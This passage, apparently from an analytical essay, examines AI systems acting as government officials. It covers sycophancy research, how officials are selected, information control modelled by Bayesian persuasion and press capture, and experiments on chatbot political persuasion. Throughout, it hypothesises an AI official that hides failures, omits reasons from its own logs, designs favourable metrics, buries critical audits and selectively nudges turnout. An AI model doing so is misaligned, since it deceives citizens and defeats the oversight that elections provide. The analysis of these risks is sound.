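where β is the strength of the training. Suppose a user states something false, and the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user the rest of the time. If agreement scores 1 and correction 0, then training with β = 1 raises agreement to about 54%, and β = 2 raises it to 76%. If corrections scored higher, agreement would fall. A model that almost never agreed at the start would hardly change. So training on preferences amplifies a tendency the model already has, provided that the scores favour it.

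Researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it in three open models after each stage of training. After the models had learned to follow instructions from example answers, but before any training on preferences, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may deserve more of the blame than users' preferences.

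*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reconciles some of the conflicting results by separating two behaviours. When a question includes someone's claim about the answer, even models fresh from their initial training on text tend to favour that claim, more so if it comes from a professor. When a user objects after the model has answered, those early models mostly keep their answers, whereas every model with later training gives them up more often. Most of the later models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones, provided that the user named an alternative.

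These findings are evidence against the idea that sycophancy begins with approval. They are weaker evidence against Williams and colleagues, because the preference training that Yang and colleagues studied used fixed sets of comparisons, while the booking model was trained repeatedly on reactions to its own latest behaviour. An AI official that kept learning from citizens' ratings would be more like the booking model.

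Sycophancy also doesn't necessarily help keep an official in power, because a merely sycophantic assistant would agree with the government's critics that the government was terrible. The threat of removal is at greater risk if the assistant is scored on approval of the government's record, because an answer that hides a failure can then score better than one that admits it.

### Choosing a better official

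Replacing officials can improve government even if none of them mind losing office. This mechanism, called selection, works if officials differ and voters can tell the better ones from the worse. Fearon's chapter made the idea popular among political scientists. Selection suits an AI that doesn't care about keeping its post, since voters can replace it like any other official.

Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, asked whether voters succeed in selecting good politicians in the long run. In their model, some politicians always make an effort, while opportunists would rather hold office without making any. Voters see results that reflect effort imperfectly, and they can replace the incumbent with someone drawn at random from the same pool. When the threat of removal is strong enough to keep opportunists working, everyone may work hard, but shirking may also keep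 recurring. When the threat is too weak, voters always end up with a good politician, whom they keep permanently. This result is encouraging for the case of an official indifferent to removal, since the threat would be too weak to motivate such an official.

This argument depends on assumptions that AI officials might not meet. Each new politician's character has to be independent of the last one's, but two versions of a system from the same company may share a fault. Replacing a politician has to be fairly easy. Each politician's character also has to stay fixed, but a software update can change an AI's character overnight, and its record is then evidence about a system that no longer exists. “Eventually” could also mean a great many terms.

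In some ways an AI's record could be better evidence than a politician's. If several cities use the same version, voters in one can learn from what happened in the others, and a complete log of its decisions could show far more about its work than anyone knows about a minister's. But voters usually judge by what they and the people around them have experienced. An official that behaved like the therapy model would treat 98% of citizens properly, so most would have no complaint.

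An official that cares about re-election may also hide its character by doing what voters like until it no longer risks removal. Smart and Sturm (2013) argue that term limits can serve voters even though elections discipline politicians. In their model, officials know more than voters about whether a policy will work, and some are public-spirited while others are biased. When officials have less at stake in re-election, voters may find it easier to tell the two kinds apart, which would be an advantage of an AI that is indifferent to re-election.

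Voters could also rely on tests, which nobody can make a politician take, but tests can miss manipulation. Williams and colleagues gave their manipulative models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often barely changed. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but did little to stop the manipulation. Another AI could identify the blatant cases, but only by reading conversations like those used in training, which outsiders don't normally have.

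The developer's history may help where tests don't. Voters could ask whether its earlier systems behaved in use as they had in tests, and whether it reported their faults before others found them. Openness about training matters too. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy through each stage of training only because the developers of their three models had published the intermediate versions and most of the training data. A government that buys a closed system has no such evidence to show its voters unless the developer agrees to release it.

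## What voters learn when the official controls the information

Even if voters can't learn how a company trained an AI official, they can judge it by what it does in office, as long as they can find out what that is. The official may have considerable control over what they find out. Information control means deciding what voters can learn about an official's conduct, rather than arguing with them about it. For example, a minister can avoid having to defend hospital waiting times by never publishing them.

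### Where an AI official could control information

An AI official can first shape what voters learn when it keeps the record. An AI that awards contracts may also write the log of how it scored the bidders, and no auditor can later recover a reason that it never wrote down. It can also shape the summaries people rely on, because almost nobody will read a thousand tender files. Reporters and members of parliament will ask for a few pages instead, which will leave most things out. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, mention the concern that AI summaries may omit essential details or distort the meaning. An AI that answers citizens' questions can select what it tells each one, so that someone who asks why a road is unfinished hears about the wet spring but not about the contractor. An AI that ranks sources can leave a critical audit online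 but list it below thirty press releases from the ministry.

Gaps in the record do the most damage because they carry over into every later summary and answer, however honest the system that writes it. A suspicious citizen can ask another assistant for a second summary or read the files, but neither will supply what the record leaves out. Record-keeping is therefore the worst job to leave to the official whom voters are judging, although it is also the dullest and probably the least likely to become an election issue.

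An AI official could mislead voters without lying or intending to deceive them. A system trained on citizens' ratings, like Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, might learn to leave out bad news about its ministry. Summerfield and colleagues argue that even weak biases could shift political beliefs when so many people consult the same few systems, though they found that public chatbots mostly gave balanced answers about politics.

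### Bayesian persuasion

Discounting information according to who supplies it is not enough to protect voters, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, a prosecutor decides what investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge, who knows that he always wants a conviction. The judge is Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The prosecutor can still get her to convict twice as many people as are guilty.

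The same numbers can apply to an election. Suppose that 30 of every 100 incumbents are good and 70 are bad, and that voters keep an incumbent only if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. With no information, voters would remove all 100, since each is only 30% likely to be good. With full information, they would keep the 30 good ones.

Now let the incumbent design the test by which voters will judge it. The test passes every good incumbent and a share x of the bad ones. Voters who see a pass will keep the incumbent as long as

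0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) ≥ 0.5,

which holds for any x up to 3/7. At x = 3/7, the test passes the 30 good incumbents and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A pass therefore means an even chance that the incumbent is good, which is just enough. Voters keep 60 incumbents in 100, half of them wrongly, although they know how the test works and make no mistake in their reasoning.

The voters also gain nothing from the test, even though they learn something true about every incumbent and nobody lies to them. If they ignored all information and removed everyone, they would be right 70 times in 100. With the test, they keep 30 good incumbents and remove 40 bad ones, so they are again right 70 times in 100.

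An AI official running a health service could design such a test by choosing what to measure. Suppose it reports the share of patients who get a first appointment within four weeks. Every well-run service would meet a reasonable target, but so would a badly run service that saw patients quickly once and then left them waiting a year for treatment.

The incumbent's best policy depends on how good voters already think incumbents are. If voters thought incumbents 60% likely to be good, they would keep all of them by default, and information could only hurt an incumbent. By Kamenica and Gentzkow's result, a trusted incumbent would then do best to tell voters nothing, whereas an unpopular one would publish carefully chosen figures. An AI that people already trusted as an assistant might prefer silence from its first day in office.

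### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the incumbent can commit to a test before anyone knows the result, and cannot hide or alter the result afterwards. Without that commitment, an incumbent that failed the test would be tempted to announce a pass. Voters would learn to ignore its announcements, and in this example they would go back to removing every incumbent.

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases in which it roughly holds. American prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that helps the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone. The outcome is the same under a slightly weaker assumption, in which the sender can withhold the result but not forge it, and the receiver knows which test the sender ran. If the sender cannot commit at all, the example still gives an upper limit on what it could gain from a receiver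 who reasons correctly.

Software may come closer to this kind of commitment than a human minister can, because a program applies the same rule to every case, and a government can publish the rule and let outsiders check it. In the model, voters believe a pass because they know the rule, so publishing a rule the incumbent chose helps the incumbent, even though people usually regard such openness as a safeguard. Voters would gain more from having someone else choose the test. A company that can update the system overnight is less able to commit to a rule, so its reports should be less persuasive.

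The example also has one office, one question, and voters who all start from the same belief and apply the same standard. These voters could reduce the incumbent's gain by requiring better than even odds before renewing it, which is a matter for the renewal rules. Real voters are less careful, which makes the problem worse because the upper limit holds only when voters consider how easy the test was. If the test passed all 100 incumbents, voters who took every pass at face value would keep them all.

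### Adding an independent press

Now suppose an independent press exposes a share q of bad incumbents and never accuses a good one. If the official left its test unchanged, wrongful re-elections would fall by the same share. With q = 0.4, the press would catch 12 of the 30 bad incumbents who pass, leaving 18.

But the official can make the test easier. At q = 0.4, 42 bad incumbents escape exposure, and the test can pass 30 of them before a pass stops being convincing. In general, the test can pass a share 3 / (7(1 − q)) of the unexposed bad incumbents. That share reaches 1 when q is 4/7, or about 57%. Above that point, the official runs out of unexposed bad incumbents to pass.

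| Share of bad incumbents exposed (q) | Bad incumbents not exposed, per 100 incumbents | Wrongly kept | Kept in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 42 | 30 | 60 |
| 4/7 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 14 | 44 |

Here, a press that exposes half of all bad incumbents does not reduce the number who survive, because it catches incumbents whom the official's own test would otherwise have failed. The result is extreme because it requires the official to know q and adjust its test exactly. It also treats incumbents as good or bad by nature, and so leaves out the press's deterrent effect on incumbents who could behave either way. But it gives a reason not to be reassured merely because journalists keep finding scandals, since the official may be relying on them to do so.

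### What it costs to silence the press

An official could also try to silence the press instead of working around it. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat 2006) calculates the cost. In its model, *n* media outlets hold the same proof that the incumbent is bad. The story's audience is worth *a* in revenue, which the outlets that publish it share equally. The incumbent can offer each outlet money or favours to keep quiet. Favours are often a wasteful way to pay someone, so giving an outlet a benefit worth 1 costs the incumbent τ.

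Let there be five outlets and an audience worth 2. If all five publish, each earns 0.4, and one might expect each to sell its silence for about that much. But if the other four have agreed to keep quiet, the fifth could publish alone and earn the whole 2. The incumbent therefore has to pay every outlet as if it were the only one with the story. Paying four of the five would be useless, since a single report informs all the voters. The incumbent buys silence only if

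nτa ≤ V,

where V is again the value of keeping office. With V = 10, τ = 1 and a = 2, it can just afford five outlets. A sixth would raise the bill to 12, so it gives up and pays nobody. If favours cost twice as much to deliver, it can afford only two.

In one extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on investigation, and only those that investigate well are worth capturing. The rest stay free because they seldom find anything, so a country with dozens of independent outlets might still have no independent reporting that matters. In another extension, bad incumbents choose how much to steal. Besley and Prat point out that a lack of scandals can then mean either a very independent press, which deters misconduct, or a very obedient one.

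They compared these predictions with data from 88 countries. In countries where the state owned at least 30% of the market among the five biggest newspapers, the country's chief executive had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Corruption was also 1.24 points higher on a scale from 0 to 6. The gaps were similar for countries where the top five outlets held more than three quarters of the market. These are correlations, as they acknowledge. Captured newspapers may prolong a ruler's time in office, but long-serving rulers may also be the ones who take over newspapers.

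Besley and Prat's model suggests that officials could suppress bad news more easily if the public relied on a few AI systems. If most people get their political news from three assistants, n, the number of outlets, is three at most. Fifty apps built on one company's AI model would count as one outlet, because a single instruction to that company could silence all of them. AI companies may also be easy to influence, because governments award them contracts, approve their data centres and decide how strictly to enforce copyright. Besley and Prat expected outlets to be easier to influence when their owners had other business interests. An AI company could also gain less than a newspaper from reporting a scandal, because people choose an assistant mostly for other reasons. If the company behind the AI official also runs the assistant that citizens consult, the official may not need to influence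 any outside company.

A government may have trouble using bribes to control what AI models tell voters. An AI company with customers in many countries might lose more abroad by accepting a bribe than any one government could offer it. People can also download some models and run them on their own machines, and no government can control every copy through bribes. But a downloaded model has no reporters and can pass on only what somebody has found out, so ten models that rely on the same two newspapers can't supply the reporting that a third would add.

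In the model, one honest outlet is enough to inform voters because everybody hears what it reports. This is plausible for television, since people talk about what they watched, but an AI assistant's answer in a private conversation reaches only one person. An honest assistant with a tenth of the users might therefore leave the other nine tenths as ignorant as before.

### Bribes in Peru and independent television in Russia

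*How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) is based on a rare set of records kept by a corrupt official, rather than on a model. Vladimiro Montesinos ran the intelligence service, and much else, under Peru's president Alberto Fujimori. He bribed politicians, judges and media owners, demanded written receipts and had the negotiations videotaped. The evidence covers 1998 to 2000, when he was working to get Fujimori a third term.

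He paid less than $300,000 a month for a majority in Congress, perhaps $250,000 for judges (a figure that is partly a guess), and more than $3 million for the television channels. The owners of Channel 2 received $500,000 a month under a contract that let him review each day's news before it aired and barred any mention of candidates without his written approval.

McMillan and Zoido conclude from these prices that television was the strongest check on the government. Television must have mattered a great deal, since Montesinos would hardly have spent $3 million a month on something worth less to him. But the prices don't show that it was a stronger check than the courts, because a judge's low price shows what the judge would accept, not what his rulings were worth to Montesinos. Television companies had far more revenue to lose by staying silent, so Besley and Prat's model would predict a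 higher price for them.

Montesinos left a few outlets alone because he thought them too small to matter. On one tape he dismisses the newspaper *El Comercio* for printing only 80,000 copies, when Channel 4 reached two million people. He also didn't bribe Channel N, a cable channel owned by *El Comercio* with tens of thousands of subscribers. About three and a half months after Fujimori's re-election, Channel N was the first to show a tape Montesinos had made of himself paying an opposition congressman $15,000 to change sides. More tapes followed on television, and the government fell. As in the model, one free outlet was enough, but it had evidence too blatant for any commentary to explain away.

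An AI official might not need as large an operation as Montesinos, who dealt with more than 1,600 people and boasted of monitoring the news around the clock to check what the channels broadcast. An instruction to an AI system takes effect in all its conversations at once. Perhaps a dozen people would have to know about the instruction, so there would be fewer people to pay and fewer who could leak it.

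The Peruvian evidence shows how much the government valued silence, but not how many votes that silence changed. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) estimated how access to independent television changed votes in Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999. NTV was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and its signal reached about three quarters of the population. The paper compared results in places with and without the signal, because access was largely accidental once other differences between the places were accounted for. Access to NTV lowered the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points.

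That is a very large effect for one channel, and there are reasons to expect a smaller one elsewhere. The government's party, Unity, was only a few months old, so few voters had any attachment to it. NTV's owner also favoured some of Unity's rivals, so the estimate mixes the effect of learning facts with the effect of hearing one side's case. This matters less here, because a government that removes the channel removes both. The state-controlled company Gazprom took over NTV in 2001.

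### Rulers who lost anyway

*Informational Autocrats*, by the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman (2019), argues that many modern authoritarian governments survive by persuading the public that they are competent. They rely less on terror than their predecessors did. They hold elections, and they buy off or censor the better-informed minority who know otherwise. But a reputation for competence is hard to maintain when people's own lives are getting worse. Some governments with most of the advantages the paper describes have lost elections. Poland's Law and Justice party lost its majority in October 2023 even though public television favored it, and Hungary is a stronger case.

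Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed Hungary for sixteen years when the country voted on 12 April 2026. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), which civil society groups compiled, states that media friendly to the government made up more than 80% of traditional media. The state also campaigned. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from the main international election observers, describes official letters in which the prime minister repeated his party's warnings about the war in Ukraine. Government bodies sent similar messages using personal data that citizens had supplied when they registered for public programmes. The observers concluded that there was no level playing field.

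Fidesz lost heavily to the opposition party Tisza, which had 53.6% of the vote to Fidesz's 37.8% with nearly all the ballots counted, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban* (2026). *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review by the advocacy group D-Hub, cites a later count that gives Tisza 141 of the 199 seats. *Hungary’s parliamentary elections* (2026), a summary by the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE), puts turnout at 79.56%.

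Demeny and Krekó (2026), in *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story*, offer several explanations. Tisza campaigned on prices, public services and corruption, and voters had their own evidence about these issues. Its leader, Péter Magyar, had come from inside Fidesz, and he warned supporters of smears before they appeared, so people expected them. The share of Hungarians who saw a threat of war, the government's main theme, fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. By June 2025 more people expected Tisza to win than Fidesz. Madison's point that people draw strength from believing others agree with them applies here, although in this case the effect worked against the government.

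Bad services and corruption cannot be the whole explanation, as Demeny and Krekó acknowledge, because Hungary had both in 2014, 2018 and 2022, when Fidesz won. If control of information delayed Fidesz's defeat by three elections, it helped the party considerably. The change seems to be that voters now had a credible alternative and a way to hear from it. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages. Political Capital found that Fidesz politicians posted online twice as often as Tisza's, but Tisza's candidates reached two to three times as many people. By then, a ban on political advertising had taken away the channel that Fidesz used to dominate. ODIHR also reported that candidates could campaign freely. In terms of the earlier example, the government never got q close to zero.

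AI played a limited part. ODIHR observed AI-generated videos meant to discredit opponents, including one on the official Fidesz account in which a girl asks about her father, who is then executed, apparently in the war. The post was labelled as AI-generated. *Breaking the Spell* calls Orbán's use of AI a flop. But these videos were advertisements that voters could recognise and laugh at. Hungarians did not depend on a government system to answer their questions or summarise the news, so the election did not test the kind of control that an AI official could have.

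Two things that helped Hungarian voters might not help voters judging an AI. One is personal experience. A patient knows how long she has waited, but she needs someone else's figures to know whether her wait was typical or whose fault it was. An AI assistant could separately tell each of ten thousand patients that her case was unusual.

Demeny and Krekó argue that the Fidesz government also came to believe its own publicity and so failed to see why Tisza appealed to people. An AI official that took thousands of questions a day would know what was troubling citizens long before any pollster did. Elections are supposed to encourage it to use that knowledge to fix the problem, but it could also use it to decide which figures to stop publishing.

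### Asking AI about elections

How much an AI official could hide also depends on how many people get their political information from AI. In 2024, Summerfield and colleagues wrote that more than 100 million people used public chatbots each month. That figure doesn't show how many of them asked about politics, and it leaves out people who get AI information indirectly, such as voters who read an article by a reporter who relied on an AI summary.

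Chatbots also make unintentional mistakes. Summerfield and colleagues warned that their answers could be poorly sourced, untruthful or overconfident, although developers were getting better at steering them towards accurate statements. Such mistakes would make it harder to tell when a system had left things out on purpose.

If a government's assistant failed to mention a damaging audit, its operator could call the omission a mistake. Critics would have to show that the assistant missed damaging facts more often than harmless ones, which might require asking several systems hundreds of identically worded questions. They could easily check answers about how to vote, because election offices publish the correct information. But if they asked how an AI official scored a tender, the only record of the correct answer may be in the official's own log.

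## How far AI can change voters' minds and actions

Even if voters know an AI official's record, the official can still try to influence how they judge it. How much it could sway them by argument depends on its persuasion effect and its reach. The persuasion effect is the average change in people who received a message compared with similar people who did not, usually measured in percentage points. Reach is the share of voters who receive the message. Researchers have measured AI's persuasion effect in experiments with tens of thousands of people, but they know much less about its reach.

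### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults for the largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The models had instructions to argue for set positions, which covered 707 issues. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

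On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's position. Using ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4. What developers did after the initial training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. Models told to present facts and evidence moved opinion 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could.

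Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government that wanted a persuasive assistant would therefore not need the most advanced model or the cooperation of the company that makes it.

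The small effect of personalisation suggests that an AI official's files on every citizen would not be its main advantage as a persuader. However, these models received at most people's opinions and nine demographic and political details, and a tax office has much more information than that.

Conversation itself seems to make AI more persuasive. In the *Science* study, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* study is much larger, so it is better able to detect a difference of a few points.

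Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered seven models from four American companies. One test concerned letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A video of under a minute, in which a person argued for the policy, raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 points, while chatbots arguing for it raised the share by 20.3 points. The comparison favours the chatbots because they typically wrote more than 600 words to each person, but the result would still be useful to a campaign choosing between the two methods.

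Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The advice to use facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Chen and colleagues found that people changed their minds more when the model urged them to act, such as by calling a representative, but no more when it gave many sources and numbers. These are only correlations, and a model may suggest action because the person already agrees. So a voter or regulator can't yet recognise a persuasive system by its style.

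### The cost in accuracy

The *Science* study checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, using an AI with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

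Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most persuasive settings. The effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations averaged 22.5 checkable claims, four times the usual number, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% normally.

Models seem to persuade people by making many claims, rather than by making false ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. Models probably get more wrong as they make more claims. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said that a bot that runs out of accurate evidence starts “grasping at straws”, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

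An AI official defending its own record would be less likely to run out of true things to say, because it has the files. In one conversation, it could make thirty true claims about the contracts that went well, and a rule against false statements would not stop it.

### Presidential candidates and a ballot measure

People tend to have firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies, and AI moves those views less. In an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model randomly assigned to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and that about a third of the change remained a month later. They put the effect of political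 advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

According to Nature Asia, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding this from them. People who initially opposed the candidate changed their views more than those who already supported the candidate. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated* reports that even strong partisans changed their views somewhat.

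The effects were larger in experiments on the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants respectively. They were largest, at more than 10 points, among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. In all the countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. If a model's accuracy depends on whom it argues for, fact-checking it under one government may be a poor guide to its accuracy under the next.

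How an AI official appears on the ballot could therefore matter as much as how persuasive it is. In a general election, voters would mainly be choosing between familiar parties, so the American result of 2 to 3 points is probably the better guide. If Albanians instead voted on Diella alone, few would have long-standing opinions on whether software should help award public contracts. The Massachusetts result would then be the better guide, although it comes from only 500 people.

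### A contest with expert humans

An incumbent's rivals can argue back, so it matters whether people can match AI at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question, with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, AI systems and human persuaders argued for the same positions on ten British policy questions. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

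Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of an online survey panel. Others were the top performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment included professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

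| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Some would have changed their answers anyway, so the gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48% alone.

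Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. (The lead of 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three experiments, while 6.0 is its lead in the debaters' own experiment.)

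The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether listeners thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to how much of what they heard was wrong.

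The AI's advantage in these experiments thus seems to come mostly from how much it can say in a short time. An opposition politician on a doorstep cannot make 37 claims in 14 minutes, or rebut them all if the voter has just heard them from an AI. But the humans in the experiment were strangers to the people they were persuading. Friends or a familiar local doctor might do better, and an AI assistant that someone had used for years might too.

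In September 2026, about ten months after most of the conversations, the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the participants and found that the effects had faded. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

### From opinions to actions

People whose opinions change may not vote differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured what 14,779 people in the UK did after talking to an AI. The AI tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects that included nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates. In the first experiment, people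 the AI tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most extra signatures. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second, and found no reliable correlation between the two effects in either. With so few comparisons, they could have missed a modest correlation. But supplying information about the issue, which was among the best strategies for changing opinions, produced the fewest extra signatures. The best strategy for signatures let the model combine several techniques, such as helping people plan when to act and appealing to how they saw themselves.

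Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. An AI official might therefore gain votes without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 500 people support the government, 500 oppose it, and 60% of each group usually vote, giving each side 300 votes. If the state's assistant persuaded another 5% of the government's supporters to vote, and said nothing to anyone else, the government would win by 325 votes to 300. Reminding people to vote is normally a public service, and nobody who received a reminder could tell that others had not.

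However, people who sign an online petition at the end of a paid survey may not go to a polling station. In one test in the contest with human experts, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. An AI official that wanted to affect turnout would probably have to act near polling day.

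### Reasons to expect less

Much of the sceptics' case comes from the researchers who ran these experiments. They paid their participants, who therefore had a reason to read long political messages that most people have little interest in reading. Conversations in the contest with human experts typically lasted 14 minutes. In their paper on that contest, Hackenburg and colleagues note that a message's audience size usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, so a mediocre message can have more effect than an excellent one if far more people see it.

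Voters also hear from the other side. Vargiu and Nai point out that, outside the laboratory, many messages compete for people's attention and people can ignore any of them. If two parties use equally good chatbots and reach the same number of people, much of the effect should cancel out.

Partisan loyalty is another obstacle, especially when people think the AI takes sides. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economics with ChatGPT. Some first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's leaders. This reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. The participants who received this warning also wrote more and argued back.

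A general warning may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection when participants read a short warning before an AI tried to change their views. In one experiment, some were also told the AI's motives. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated made them no less persuasive. Telling voters whose side an AI is on may help them more than just telling them that it is an AI.

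These objections are good reasons not to expect a party's chatbot to move a national vote by 10 points. But ChatGPT still had 72% of its effect on people who had just learned that it was biased against them.

### Reach multiplied by effect

If an AI changes the votes of the people it reaches and nobody else's, the change in vote share is

shift = reach × effect.

An AI that reaches 20% of voters and has a 2-point effect on them shifts the result by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. One that reaches 60% with a 10-point effect shifts it by 6 points.

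| Reach | 2-point effect | 5-point effect | 10-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

In a two-way race, one side gains what the other loses, so a 6-point shift would turn a defeat by 45% to 55% into a win by 51% to 49%. A shift of 0.4 points would matter only if the losing side already had at least 49.6%, and elections are rarely that close.

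The table treats the effect as a change in votes, but most of the experiments measured changes on a scale of opinion. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 will still vote against them. Suppose people vote for a candidate when their support is above 50, and 6% of voters are spread evenly between 40 and 60. Each point in that range then contains 0.3% of voters, so a 3-point shift wins over 0.9%. If 40% of voters were in that range, as might happen on an unfamiliar question, the same shift would win over 6%. A 3-point change in opinion can therefore change the vote by less or more than 3 points.

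The shift fades with time, and opposing persuasion can offset part of it. If a 10-point effect faded as much as the AI's did in the contest with human experts, an AI that reached 60% of voters many months before the election would shift the result by about 0.9 points instead of 6. If a rival AI reached 20% of voters just before polling day with a 10-point effect in the other direction, it would cancel 2 of the 6 points.

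### An official that citizens have to consult

Limited reach is the constraint an AI official would escape most easily. A party has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, but citizens come to the state's assistant because they need documents such as birth certificates. The 20,000 interactions a day cited in Diella's script would amount to more than seven million a year, or about three for each resident of Albania, which is more contact than most campaigns could hope for.

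Attention would be harder to get. People who want a birth certificate are not there to discuss the government, and an assistant that kept them for 14 minutes to defend its record would irritate them and attract press coverage. It might instead add a paragraph to the end of an answer. In the *Science* study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, although the researchers had paid people to read it. An assistant's ordinary answers also offer chances to persuade, since someone who asks why their permit is late will probably read the explanation.

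A state's assistant could also make up for fading effects by talking to people again. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations add up, keep an effect from fading or simply bore people. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a subject for future research. The answer matters more for an AI official than for a party, which may get only one conversation with each voter.

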